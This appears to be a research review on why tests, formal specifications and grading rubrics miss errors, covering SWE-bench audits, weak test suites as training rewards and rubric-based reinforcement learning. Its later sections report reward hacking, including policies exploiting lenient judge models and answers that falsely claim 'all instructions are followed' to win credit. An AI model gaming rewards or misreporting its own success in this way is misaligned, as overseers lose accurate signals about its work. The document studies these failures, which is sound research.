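*Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) gives two conditions on the rule for choosing tests that together let a single successful finite suite prove a program correct. The rule must be *reliable*, meaning that the program either passes every suite the rule can choose or fails every one. It must also be *valid*, meaning that if the program has an error, at least one such suite reveals it. The theorem is hard to use because showing that a rule is reliable can be as difficult as showing that the program is correct. Popular rules of thumb, such as running every statement and every path through the code,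 don't guarantee both conditions. For example, `divide` has one statement and one path, and the test `divide(6, 3)` covers both, but passing it doesn't show that the function is correct for other inputs. Researchers soon recognised that no general procedure can supply a rule that meets both conditions for every program.

Choosing tests well still helps a lot. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) built tests for programming-contest problems in several steps and measured their precision, the share of passing programs that were correct. The programs in this table came from a model with 7 billion parameters. Contest websites, or their official tests, determined which programs were correct.

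| Tests | Average precision | Precision on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs written directly by a language model | 42% | 8% |
| Plus random inputs, or inputs for each type of output | 65% | 48% |
| Plus inputs designed to break flawed solutions | 79% | 56% |

The tests rejected many more wrong programs while still passing about 92% of correct ones. On the hardest problems, though, 44% of the programs that passed the best test suite were wrong.

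Many wrong programs gave correct answers, but too slowly. In one problem, a program must compute the total distance from every point in a branching tree to its root. The obvious method walks each path separately. On a random tree with 100,000 points, it takes roughly a million steps because the paths are short. If the points form a single chain, it takes about 5 billion steps and runs out of time. A random generator would practically never produce a chain, so somebody has to think of including one in the tests.

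### One statement about every input

A *formal specification* states in mathematical language what must be true of the output for every permitted input, so the inputs don't have to be listed. *A position paper on Software Reliability* describes a specification as a contract between a program's writer and its user, which fixes what the program achieves but not how it does so.

For a function that turns a list $x$ into a sorted list $y$ of length $m$, the specification has two parts:

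$$\text{for every } x:\quad y_1\le y_2\le\dots\le y_m\quad\text{and}\quad \text{count}(v,y)=\text{count}(v,x)\ \text{for every value } v$$

A sorting program's output must be in order and contain each value exactly as often as the input does. These two criteria cover infinitely many test cases.

A tester can check them in two ways. *Property-based testing* generates random lists, runs the function and checks both parts on each result. The tester doesn't have to work out expected answers by hand, but the method only samples inputs, so the $3/n$ bound still applies. *Formal verification* proves that the program meets the specification for every input. In a language such as Dafny, the programmer writes the specification next to the code and an automatic prover looks for a proof. If it finds none, it rejects the program, even though the program might be correct. Allowing these wrong rejections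 makes a useful prover possible despite Rice's theorem.

In 2025, language models were already fairly good at writing code and proving that it meets a formal specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on this in *A benchmark for vericoding*. At least one of the nine succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean.

### What a specification can omit

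A proof only covers what the specification requires. If the sorting specification lacked its second part, a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, since an empty list is in order. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their benchmark that a trivial solution could meet, either because a model had lost part of the meaning in translation or because the original human-written version was incomplete. They also inspected a sample of the successful solutions by hand and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from a different language.

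Specifications written by models have the same weakness. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes one for a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. For a lowercase letter, the specification requires only that the result be *some* capital letter, so a function that turned every lowercase letter into Q would pass. The specification also excludes inputs such as "+", although the function handles them. The verifier OpenJML accepted this specification, and it also accepted an empty one.

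*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrote a check that a list's length is at least zero. This is true of every list, so correct and faulty programs both pass the check.

A model that sees the code while writing the specification may also copy the code's mistakes, and the faulty code could then be proved to meet its specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this by giving models a task description together with code that was sometimes wrong. When the code was wrong, the models could produce specifications that were weak or matched the faulty behaviour, and better prompting didn't fully solve the problem.

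Even a "verified" program can give wrong answers. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reports on a system in which some generated Dafny programs contained ordinary test cases instead of a general statement about the output. During verification, Dafny assumes that the expected results in such tests hold, and it checks them only when the program runs. Verification therefore showed that these programs were well formed and would finish, but not that their answers were right.

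The two-part sorting specification fully defines the order of the output but, like the Fibonacci tests earlier, doesn't cover speed. A program that tried every possible arrangement until it found the sorted one would satisfy it. A list of 20 items has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. The specification also leaves out memory use, security and readability of the code. It replaces an endless list of inputs with a short list of properties, but somebody still has to think of those properties.

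### Tests in real projects

Most software has no formal specification, only tests that its developers wrote while building it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and writes a *patch*, a change to the code. The patch passes if the changed code passes hidden tests from the original fix.

In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They didn't know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted 68% of these. The researchers therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rates,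 and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some didn't fix the problem, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. More or better tests could catch the first two. Tests mostly can't catch the third, because a badly written program can behave identically to a well-written one.

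The study has limits. It covers three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is over a year old. The models had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally have. They also rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, so their judgement is not a fixed standard.

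Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems from the benchmark that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
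- In 18.8%, the tests checked extra features. One original fix had solved three separate problems, and its tests covered all three, but the model's instructions described only one.

The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The maintainers found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. They reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two results are compatible because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that its model kept failing, and a test that *could* reject a correct solution won't necessarily reject the one a model writes.

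OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. Its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some had overly strict tests, and others had low-coverage tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers identified low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

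Adding tests to catch more wrong programs can also make a suite reject correct ones. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) requires suites to be both *sound*, accepting the reference solution, and *discriminative*, rejecting plausible wrong ones. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to block wrong patches, 62% of the usable tests also rejected the correct patch. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-Bench Pro, but Rajan still found wrong patches that passed the tests in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

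### Thin test suites as rewards

Rajan examined training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model whose developers had used tests as the reward by keeping solutions that passed them. Of 873 solutions, 19.4% behaved differently from the official fix on a case that the task described. Many of those differences were harmless, such as a different order of results, and a reviewing model classified 6.9% of the solutions as wrong. Two other estimates, based on a second model's review, were 6.4% and 10.5%. No person checked these estimates. One of the wrong solutions was a login component that no longer checked signatures or required a secure connection.

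*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) plausibly warns that rewarding faulty code makes the policy worse, but the most careful experiment found almost no effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 basic Python tasks. One was rewarded using the original test suites, with about three tests per task, and the other using much larger suites, with about 105. Everything else was the same, and Zhang published the analysis plan in advance.

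The version with thin suites received 8.4 points more reward during training. On new tasks, graded with the large suites, it scored only 0.2 points lower, and the difference was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Two other small models gave similar results.

This was true even though the thin suites were inaccurate. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the large suites and found that about 48% were truly wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the large suites, such as tests that rejected correct code. But the untrained model already made the same mistakes, and training did not make them more common. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass, GRPO gives them the same reward, so it doesn't favour either. In about 12% of the groups with a passing program, every program that passed was wrong, so GRPO pushed the model only towards wrong code.

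Zhang could also predict which tasks would reward wrong code. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang counted how many passed the thin suite but failed the large one. The prediction was good overall but unreliable for tasks where few programs passed the thin suite. If four programs pass it and all four also pass the large one, the true rate of false successes could still be as high as 60%, by a slightly stricter version of the $3/n$ calculation.

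He, Choi and colleagues found a larger effect on harder problems. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 5,000 contest problems, using either an existing set of tests called TACO or their own stronger tests. The table gives the percentage of 105 new problems solved.

| Training | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| TACO tests | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| Stronger tests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

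With the weaker tests, training slightly lowered the model's score on a single attempt. But the researchers report one run with each set of tests, and the 2.5-point gap is only two or three problems, so chance could explain it. The gap for ten attempts is more convincing, at about eight problems. The difficulty of the tasks may explain why Zhang found a smaller effect. About 15% of the programs that passed Zhang's thin suites failed the large ones, whereas 39% of a 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed the TACO tests were wrong.

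The Qwen team removed bad tasks instead of adding tests. They used a model with access to each task's code to look for unclear instructions and for tests that didn't match the instructions, such as tests that expected a typo in the output. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The filter removes several kinds of fault, so the gain can't be credited to better coverage alone.

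All three training experiments measured success with more tests, so they could not have detected a drop in the readability that the maintainers wanted.

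## Why do open-ended tasks resist a complete list?

Nobody can list every test for a typical program, mostly because there are too many possible inputs. The criteria for open-ended tasks are hard to list for other reasons, which apply even when a few dozen criteria would be enough. Users leave some criteria unstated, and graders think of others only after reading an answer. An answer can also do well on the list and still get the main point wrong.

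### What users expect but don't ask for

Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a medical treatment probably also wants to know about side effects and cost. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls such a requirement an *implicit criterion*, a point that a well-informed person would expect even though the prompt doesn't ask for it.

Their benchmark tests "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. It has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. For each task, one person drafted the prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them, and a third made final changes. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours to make, or about 28 hours per prompt.

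Across all the criteria, implicit or not, Google's system scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%, with half credit for partly met criteria. Implicit criteria and criteria about combining information from several sources made up a combined 45–50% of the failures, partly because implicit criteria are common in the benchmark. Most of the implicit criteria that the systems failed were optional, so missing them usually made a report less thorough rather than useless.

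Experts can list some of the criteria that a task leaves unstated. Those behind ResearchRubrics did, and other researchers now do the same. *LifeSearch* (2026), another benchmark for research systems, has about 20 criteria per task, each labelled as explicit or implicit. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives separate scores for explicit and implicit criteria.

It is harder to know when such a list is finished. Explicit requirements end where the prompt ends, but what a reader might reasonably expect has no similar limit. Expectations also differ between readers. For example, the cost of a treatment matters more to a patient who has to pay for it. Additional reviewers will catch some omissions, but their approval doesn't show that nothing is missing.

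Having a language model fill in the detail doesn't seem to help either. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand the experts' criteria with qualifiers and examples, agreement between the best judge model and human graders fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Short examples in the experts' own criteria raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03.

A system that doesn't know what the reader expects can include more information. Google's reports averaged about 7,500 words and Perplexity's about 1,800. For Google's and OpenAI's systems, longer reports tended to score somewhat higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. Sharma and colleagues think this is mainly because longer reports contain more of the required information, but they can't rule out that the judge favours length.

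### What graders notice only in the answer

In a law exam, a good answer can fall outside even a carefully written list of criteria. Under German law, examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even if it differs from the model solution. In *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) points out that an expert can recognise such a solution even if no answer key includes it.

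In Nagl's example, the answer to question A, worth 4 points, determines whether question B, worth 6 points, arises. Suppose the model solution answers "yes" to A and goes on to B, but a student argues convincingly for "no", so B never comes up. If the total stays at 10, the student gets at most 4/10 for a valid solution. If the examiner removes B from the total, the student gets 4/4 for much less work. Nagl's solution is to give the alternative route its own criteria and have the examiner set a rule for the total, but this requires somebody to have thought of that route before writing its criteria.

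Judge models have trouble with such answers too. Nagl reports that on BenGER, a benchmark of German legal cases, a judge model given a reference solution disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results the writer had reached by a different route.

Experts also reveal criteria when they comment on particular passages. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that learns criteria from such comments. For research proposals, the method started with a list of five faults, such as claims without citations and research questions that are too broad, and the best version of the list had nine. In that version, the item about broad questions also covered questions that were "disjointed without a unifying focus", a fault that is easier to spot in a real proposal than to predict. The longer list seemed to cover more of what the experts cared about, but with some loss of precision.

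Adding each new criterion when somebody finds it is manageable for exams because the scripts don't change. Nagl recommends doing this, as long as the examiner records the change and regrades every script it affects. During training, however, the policy keeps writing new answers, and any of them might need a criterion that nobody has thought of yet.

There is also a good reason to fix criteria in advance. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script without a points scheme. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.5 points apart on average. In another study, a points scheme reduced the spread from 5.25 points to 2.94. A fixed list excludes any criterion that occurs to a grader halfway through, whether it is a real discovery or only that grader's preference.

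### High marks for a wrong judgment

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership have to write a judgment from a case description. To pass, they need at least 50 points out of 100 and no "cardinal errors", mistakes serious enough to fail the whole judgment.

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues had three language models take this exam (*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, 2025). The official committee and GPT-4o both graded the answers. GPT-4o used eight criteria from the committee's documentation and a twelve-point summary of the correct solution. The table shows the total scores and the scores, out of 30, for choosing and applying the right legal provisions.

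| Model | Committee, total | GPT-4o, total | Committee, provisions | GPT-4o, provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik (11 billion parameters) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee thought GPT-4.1's judgment looked authentic at first, but found it dealt with a problem that wasn't in the case. The two sets of grades were much closer on style and language. The committee gave 7, 7 and 3 points out of 10, and GPT-4o gave 8 to each.

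Nagl cites this study as evidence that a rubric doesn't catch every fundamental error, but it is better evidence that a judge can misapply one. The committee graded all three judgments on the same aspects and gave them failing totals, so experts could identify bad work with these criteria. GPT-4o had the solution, according to which the buyer should have asked a bidder for missing documents under Article 107(2) of the procurement law. Bielik's judgment relied instead on Article 107(3), which restricts such requests. GPT-4o called this a "minor discrepancy" and deducted only two points.

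A newer judge model would probably do better. The study also covers only three judgments, and the committee knew that language models had written them.

Still, GPT-4o's instructions left a gap in the list by omitting the rule that a cardinal error fails the whole judgment. Under the eight criteria alone, a judgment with 60 points and one such error would pass. Nagl suggests defining cardinal errors in advance and penalizing them, but examiners disagree about which errors should count, and nobody has tested whether such a rule would have changed GPT-4o's grades.

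The criterion about legal provisions also shows why broad coverage conflicts with easy checking. It is broad enough to cover any legal error, but checking it takes almost as much expertise as deciding the case. A narrower criterion such as "Cites Article 107(2)" would be much easier to check, but it would miss any error that whoever wrote the list had not predicted, including citing the right article but misinterpreting it.

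### A theorem about fixed lists

Could a long enough list at least predict quality reasonably well? Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove that no finite list can do this for every possible definition of quality. Take any criteria $c_1,\dots,c_n$, each of which gives a number to every pair of prompt and answer. The theorem states that there is a true reward $R$ for which

$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n,\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(R-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i c_i-\beta\right)^2\right]=\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

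The $\alpha$s are weights and $\beta$ is a constant. The left side is the average squared error of the best possible weighted sum. The right side is the error from always guessing the average reward. For this $R$, then, no weighted sum of the criteria predicts the reward better than guessing the average.

For example, suppose people accept a recipe in metric or American units, but not a mix of the two. The list has two criteria, and equal numbers of recipes meet both, only the first, only the second, and neither.

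| Weights in grams? | Oven temperature in Celsius? | True reward | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| no | no | 1 | 0.5 |

Half of the recipes in grams are good, and so are half of the others. The same is true for Celsius. Neither criterion gives any information by itself, so the best weights are zero and the best prediction is always 0.5.

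The general proof uses geometry. Treat each criterion as a vector with one coordinate for each kind of prompt and answer. All the weighted sums of $n$ criteria and a constant lie in a space of at most $n+1$ dimensions. If there are more than $n+1$ kinds of prompt and answer, at least one direction is at right angles, or *orthogonal*, to that whole space. Choose $R$ to point in that direction. It then has zero covariance with every criterion, and therefore with any weighted sum $L$ of them, so

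$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-L)^2\right]=\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(L)+\big(\mathbb{E}[R]-\mathbb{E}[L]\big)^2$$

The last two terms can't be negative, and both are zero when $L$ is the average of $R$, so no weighted sum can do better than a constant. The recipe example has four dimensions, and the constant and the two criteria take up three of them. The reward for consistent units varies only along the fourth.

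This result is weaker than it may sound, because the proof starts with a list and then constructs a reward that a weighted sum of its criteria fails to predict. Adding the criterion "uses the same system of units throughout" would be enough to predict the recipe reward perfectly. The theorem also covers only weighted sums, and the original two criteria predict the recipe reward perfectly if their product is included, since $R=1-c_1-c_2+2c_1c_2$.

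It also gives no reason to think that the reward people care about is one of these cases. The strict objective in *RLAC*, which requires an answer to meet every criterion, generally isn't. Suppose a list contains just one of those criteria, and that some answers fail it while others meet every criterion. Answers that fail it all have a reward of 0, while some that meet it have a reward of 1. The criterion is therefore correlated with the reward, and a weighted sum that includes it does better than a constant.

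Gupta and colleagues use the theorem to motivate their own method, in which a model writes new criteria for each prompt. But the theorem doesn't show that such lists are better than fixed ones, because it applies to both. If every prompt has its own list of $n$ criteria, the score on the first criterion in that list is still a single number for every pair of prompt and answer, and so is the score on each of the others. For the reasons already given, the theorem also doesn't show that these lists must fail.

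The researchers say their theorems show how fixed criteria can fail, but not that fixed criteria perform badly in complex real settings. The case for writing criteria for each prompt has to rest on experiments, such as their 2.1% improvement on RewardBench, a test of how well judges pick the better answer.

### Are merits or faults easier to list?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) argues that an answer's merits are easier to list than its possible faults. Someone writing a checklist can list the facts, warnings and formatting an answer should contain, but it is much harder to list every way an answer could be misleading, bloated, off-topic, overconfident or subtly false.

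A language model classified 12,956 criteria from the lists for 500 prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%. These figures measure what the lists contain, which may differ from what they could contain. Absence criteria have more than twice the share of the weight in the physicians' lists, so some of the imbalance may come from who writes the list rather than from how hard faults are to list.

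*When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view for tasks with many valid answers. It argues that faults are easier to list when quality mostly means the absence of errors and those errors fall into a few known types that a judge can locate. Its example is virtual try-on, in which a model edits a photograph of a person to show them wearing a particular garment. The fabric can hang in many acceptable ways, but a sleeve of the wrong length is clearly a mistake.

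They trained an image model with GRPO, using several rewards. One was a rubric, which a model wrote without a reference image because there is no single correct picture. For another, *explicit error counting*, a judge listed the errors in an image and marked each as minor or major, and a formula turned the weighted count into a score. In *implicit error counting*, the judge counted errors internally and gave only five scores from 0 to 1, for fit, colour and pattern, realism, lighting, and whether the rest of the photograph had stayed the same. The reward was their average, adjusted for differences in scale between prompts.

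The table gives the average severity-weighted number of errors after training, so lower is better. The garment came from either a product photo of it lying flat or a photo of someone else wearing it.

| Training reward | Garment lying flat | Garment worn by somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| One overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Explicit error counting | 6.03 | 5.72 |
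| Implicit error counting | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Implicit error counting did best, but only slightly better than a single overall score. The measure of success also counts errors, which may favour a reward that does the same. However, these two methods and the rubric ranked in the same order when a judge from a different developer was used. Ikezogwo and colleagues tested the idea only on virtual try-on, and they have not yet had people compare the trained models' images.

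Explicit counting failed, which casts doubt on the claim that errors are easy to list. When the judge had to write the errors down, it could find none in one image and seventeen in a nearly identical one. The successful reward used a judge's impression under five broad headings instead of a list of errors.

Ikezogwo and colleagues did succeed in using a written list of errors to measure results. The judge first listed the errors it saw in a group of images and merged them into a shared list, so nobody had to predict the errors. It then checked every image against that list. In a test with 25 groups of eight images, this method picked people's favourite image 60% of the time, compared with 30% for a rubric or an overall score.

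Any merit can be restated as the absence of a fault, since "warns about bleeding" means the same as "doesn't omit the warning about bleeding". How fully a list can cover a task depends on how much the task settles in advance. In virtual try-on, the two input photographs show what has to stay the same, so a few headings cover most faults and a judge can find them by comparing images. Ikezogwo and colleagues are probably right about tasks like this. They suggest that robot control and open-ended design are similar, but this hasn't been tested.

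Mahmoud and colleagues are right about answers that consist mainly of factual claims. A pharmacist could list the essential content for the question about warfarin and ibuprofen in a few minutes, but false sentences about the two drugs could take almost any form. The criterion "contains no false statements" would cover all of them, but the judge would then have to check every claim in the answer, as FActScore does.

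It is hard to list everything a long research report should include or every error it could contain, because readers expect things they never asked for and any of several thousand words could be wrong.

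## What does a model learn when the list leaves things out?

Training on an incomplete list can make a model worse at whatever the list omits. The risk is greatest when listed and omitted qualities compete for something limited, such as the length of an answer, because the model can then earn a higher reward by giving up the omitted ones.

### Why an omitted quality can fall without limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that the loss can be unlimited. In their mathematical model, people value several attributes of the world, and a machine maximises an objective that measures only some of them. The proof needs four assumptions:

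- A rise in any attribute, with the others unchanged, makes people better off. It also raises the objective if the objective measures that attribute.
- The attributes share limited resources, so the machine can't keep raising one without lowering another, and these trades eventually stop being worthwhile.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low before it reaches a floor.
- The machine pushes the objective as high as it will go.

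The result then holds for any incomplete choice of measured attributes and any optimisation method. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and score higher.

Suppose a writer divides ten hours between $c$ hours of adding content and $f$ hours of checking facts. Each doubling of either adds one point of quality, so the text's true quality is $\log_2 c+\log_2 f$. The objective measures only the first term.

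| Hours adding content | Hours checking facts | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.32 | 4.64 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.31 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.32 | −3.32 |

The measured score rises in every row. The true value also rises at first, because the writer had been neglecting content. By the last row, a gain of 0.01 in the measured score comes with a loss of 3.3 points of true value, and the true value keeps falling without limit as the checking time approaches zero. If the accuracy term couldn't go below 0, the true value would stop falling at 3.17.

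Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system that measures advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but not the diversity of content or the well-being of the community. The total value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair of measured attributes. They also prove that, under further assumptions, people can avoid the loss by changing the measured attributes often enough.

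Rewarding the wrong thing can do as much harm as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case where an agent gets a small reward for reaching an intermediate step toward its goal. An agent that maximises its average reward stays at that step permanently, because moving on to the goal would commit it to a long stretch with little reward.

A checklist reward fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model imperfectly. The reward stops rising once an answer meets every criterion, so the policy gains nothing by sacrificing unlisted qualities any further. A knowledgeable language model can also make an answer more complete without making it less accurate. We need experiments to measure how much of the predicted damage occurs in practice.

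### When the judge gives credit too easily

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. In an example from *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model-written list for a question about the capital of France checks only the name of the city, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

A perfect judge would still give that answer full marks, because the fault is in the list. In other cases, the list is fine but the judge misapplies it. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two failures.

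They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts, with lists from RubricHub. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers against the same lists. The panel took no part in training, so if the training judge decided that an answer met a criterion and the panel disagrees, the training judge was probably wrong.

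Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_j w_j N_j J_j}{\sum_j w_j N_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. $N_j$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J_j$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

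| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Even when a judge agrees with the panel on 83% of verdicts, its mistakes make up a much larger share of new credits than of its verdicts overall, because training selects answers that the judge scores highly. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weak judge in medicine, also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

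The rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge. When real improvement slows, mistaken credits make up a larger share of new credits even if their number stays the same. The scores are easier to interpret. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's reward kept rising. The model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% and ended at 27.7%. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the model, but the later part of the run was wasted or slightly harmful.

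### Three kinds of mistaken credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 mistaken credits from the four runs and had language models sort them by cause. They found three kinds, illustrated here with the warfarin question from earlier:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for a safer painkiller and the reason it is safer, and the judge accepts the name alone.
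- **Implied content treated as stated (34.6%).** The criterion asks the answer to advise against ibuprofen. The answer only describes the risk of bleeding, and the judge infers the advice.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The criterion asks for a warning about bleeding in the stomach, and the judge accepts a remark about stomach upset.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistakes occurred in nearly the same proportions. In about a third of the mistakes, the judge accepted one part of a requirement and overlooked another. RubricHub's instructions already limit each criterion to one requirement, so stricter editing of the lists might prevent many of these mistakes without a better judge.

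### A warning sign that needs no judge

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that uses only the policy. They put the list in the policy's prompt and have it write answers. They then compute how probable the policy finds those same answers with the list in the prompt and without it. The difference is the *self-internalization gap*:

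$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell_{\text{without}}(a_i)-\ell_{\text{with}}(a_i)\big]$$

Here $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the answers, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the list what it would write with the list.

Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing in mid-training, within 100 steps of the panel's reward peaking. The training judge's reward showed no sign of this peak.

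The practical benefit was small, though. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the training judge's reward peaked would have given a panel reward only 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, compared with at most 0.13% below when using the gap to decide when to stop. The measure also takes the list as its target, so it can't detect anything missing from the list.

In one check on this method, the untrained model earned a panel reward of 0.75 in medicine when its prompt included the list. Training with the weak judge never got the model above 0.38 without the list. The model could already do most of what the criteria required, but without the list it failed to identify which things to include.

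### A partial replication

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a sharper decline. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's lists, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers on two benchmarks outside the training data. The table gives the stronger judge's peak scores and average scores over steps 400 to 600.

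| Parameters | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

In the largest model's medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240, but the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A training judge that was always too strict or too lenient by the same amount would not produce this pattern, because its scores would rise and fall with the stronger judge's.

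Late in training, the science model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Every one ran up to the length limit, so some of the fall in science may come from answers being cut off. Like Mahmoud and colleagues, Yang and colleagues work at Scale AI, and they did one run per setting. Both of their judges used the same lists, so their results confirm that the judge failed but can't show what the lists omit.

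### Answers that praise themselves

A policy can also raise its score by telling the judge that it has succeeded. He and colleagues noticed early examples of this in 2025, such as the remark "all instructions are followed". In one of their published samples, the prompt asked for a few jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The model added notes explaining how the jokes met the requirements, said it had followed the instructions, revised one joke and then wrote out the whole set again, until the text broke off. When the training lists included criteria against self-evaluation and unfinished answers, the model wrote five jokes and nothing else.

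A better judge helped as well. When asked for a child's party invitation with only five exclamation marks, the model trained with an ordinary judge counted its exclamation marks and repeatedly rewrote the invitation. The model trained with a specially trained judge wrote only one invitation, but used about twice as many exclamation marks as allowed. He et al. give these as examples and don't report how often such answers occurred.

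*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes similar claims of correctness in training on RubricHub's lists. At step 600 of one run, all eight sampled answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the lists gave the policy no further training signal on those prompts.

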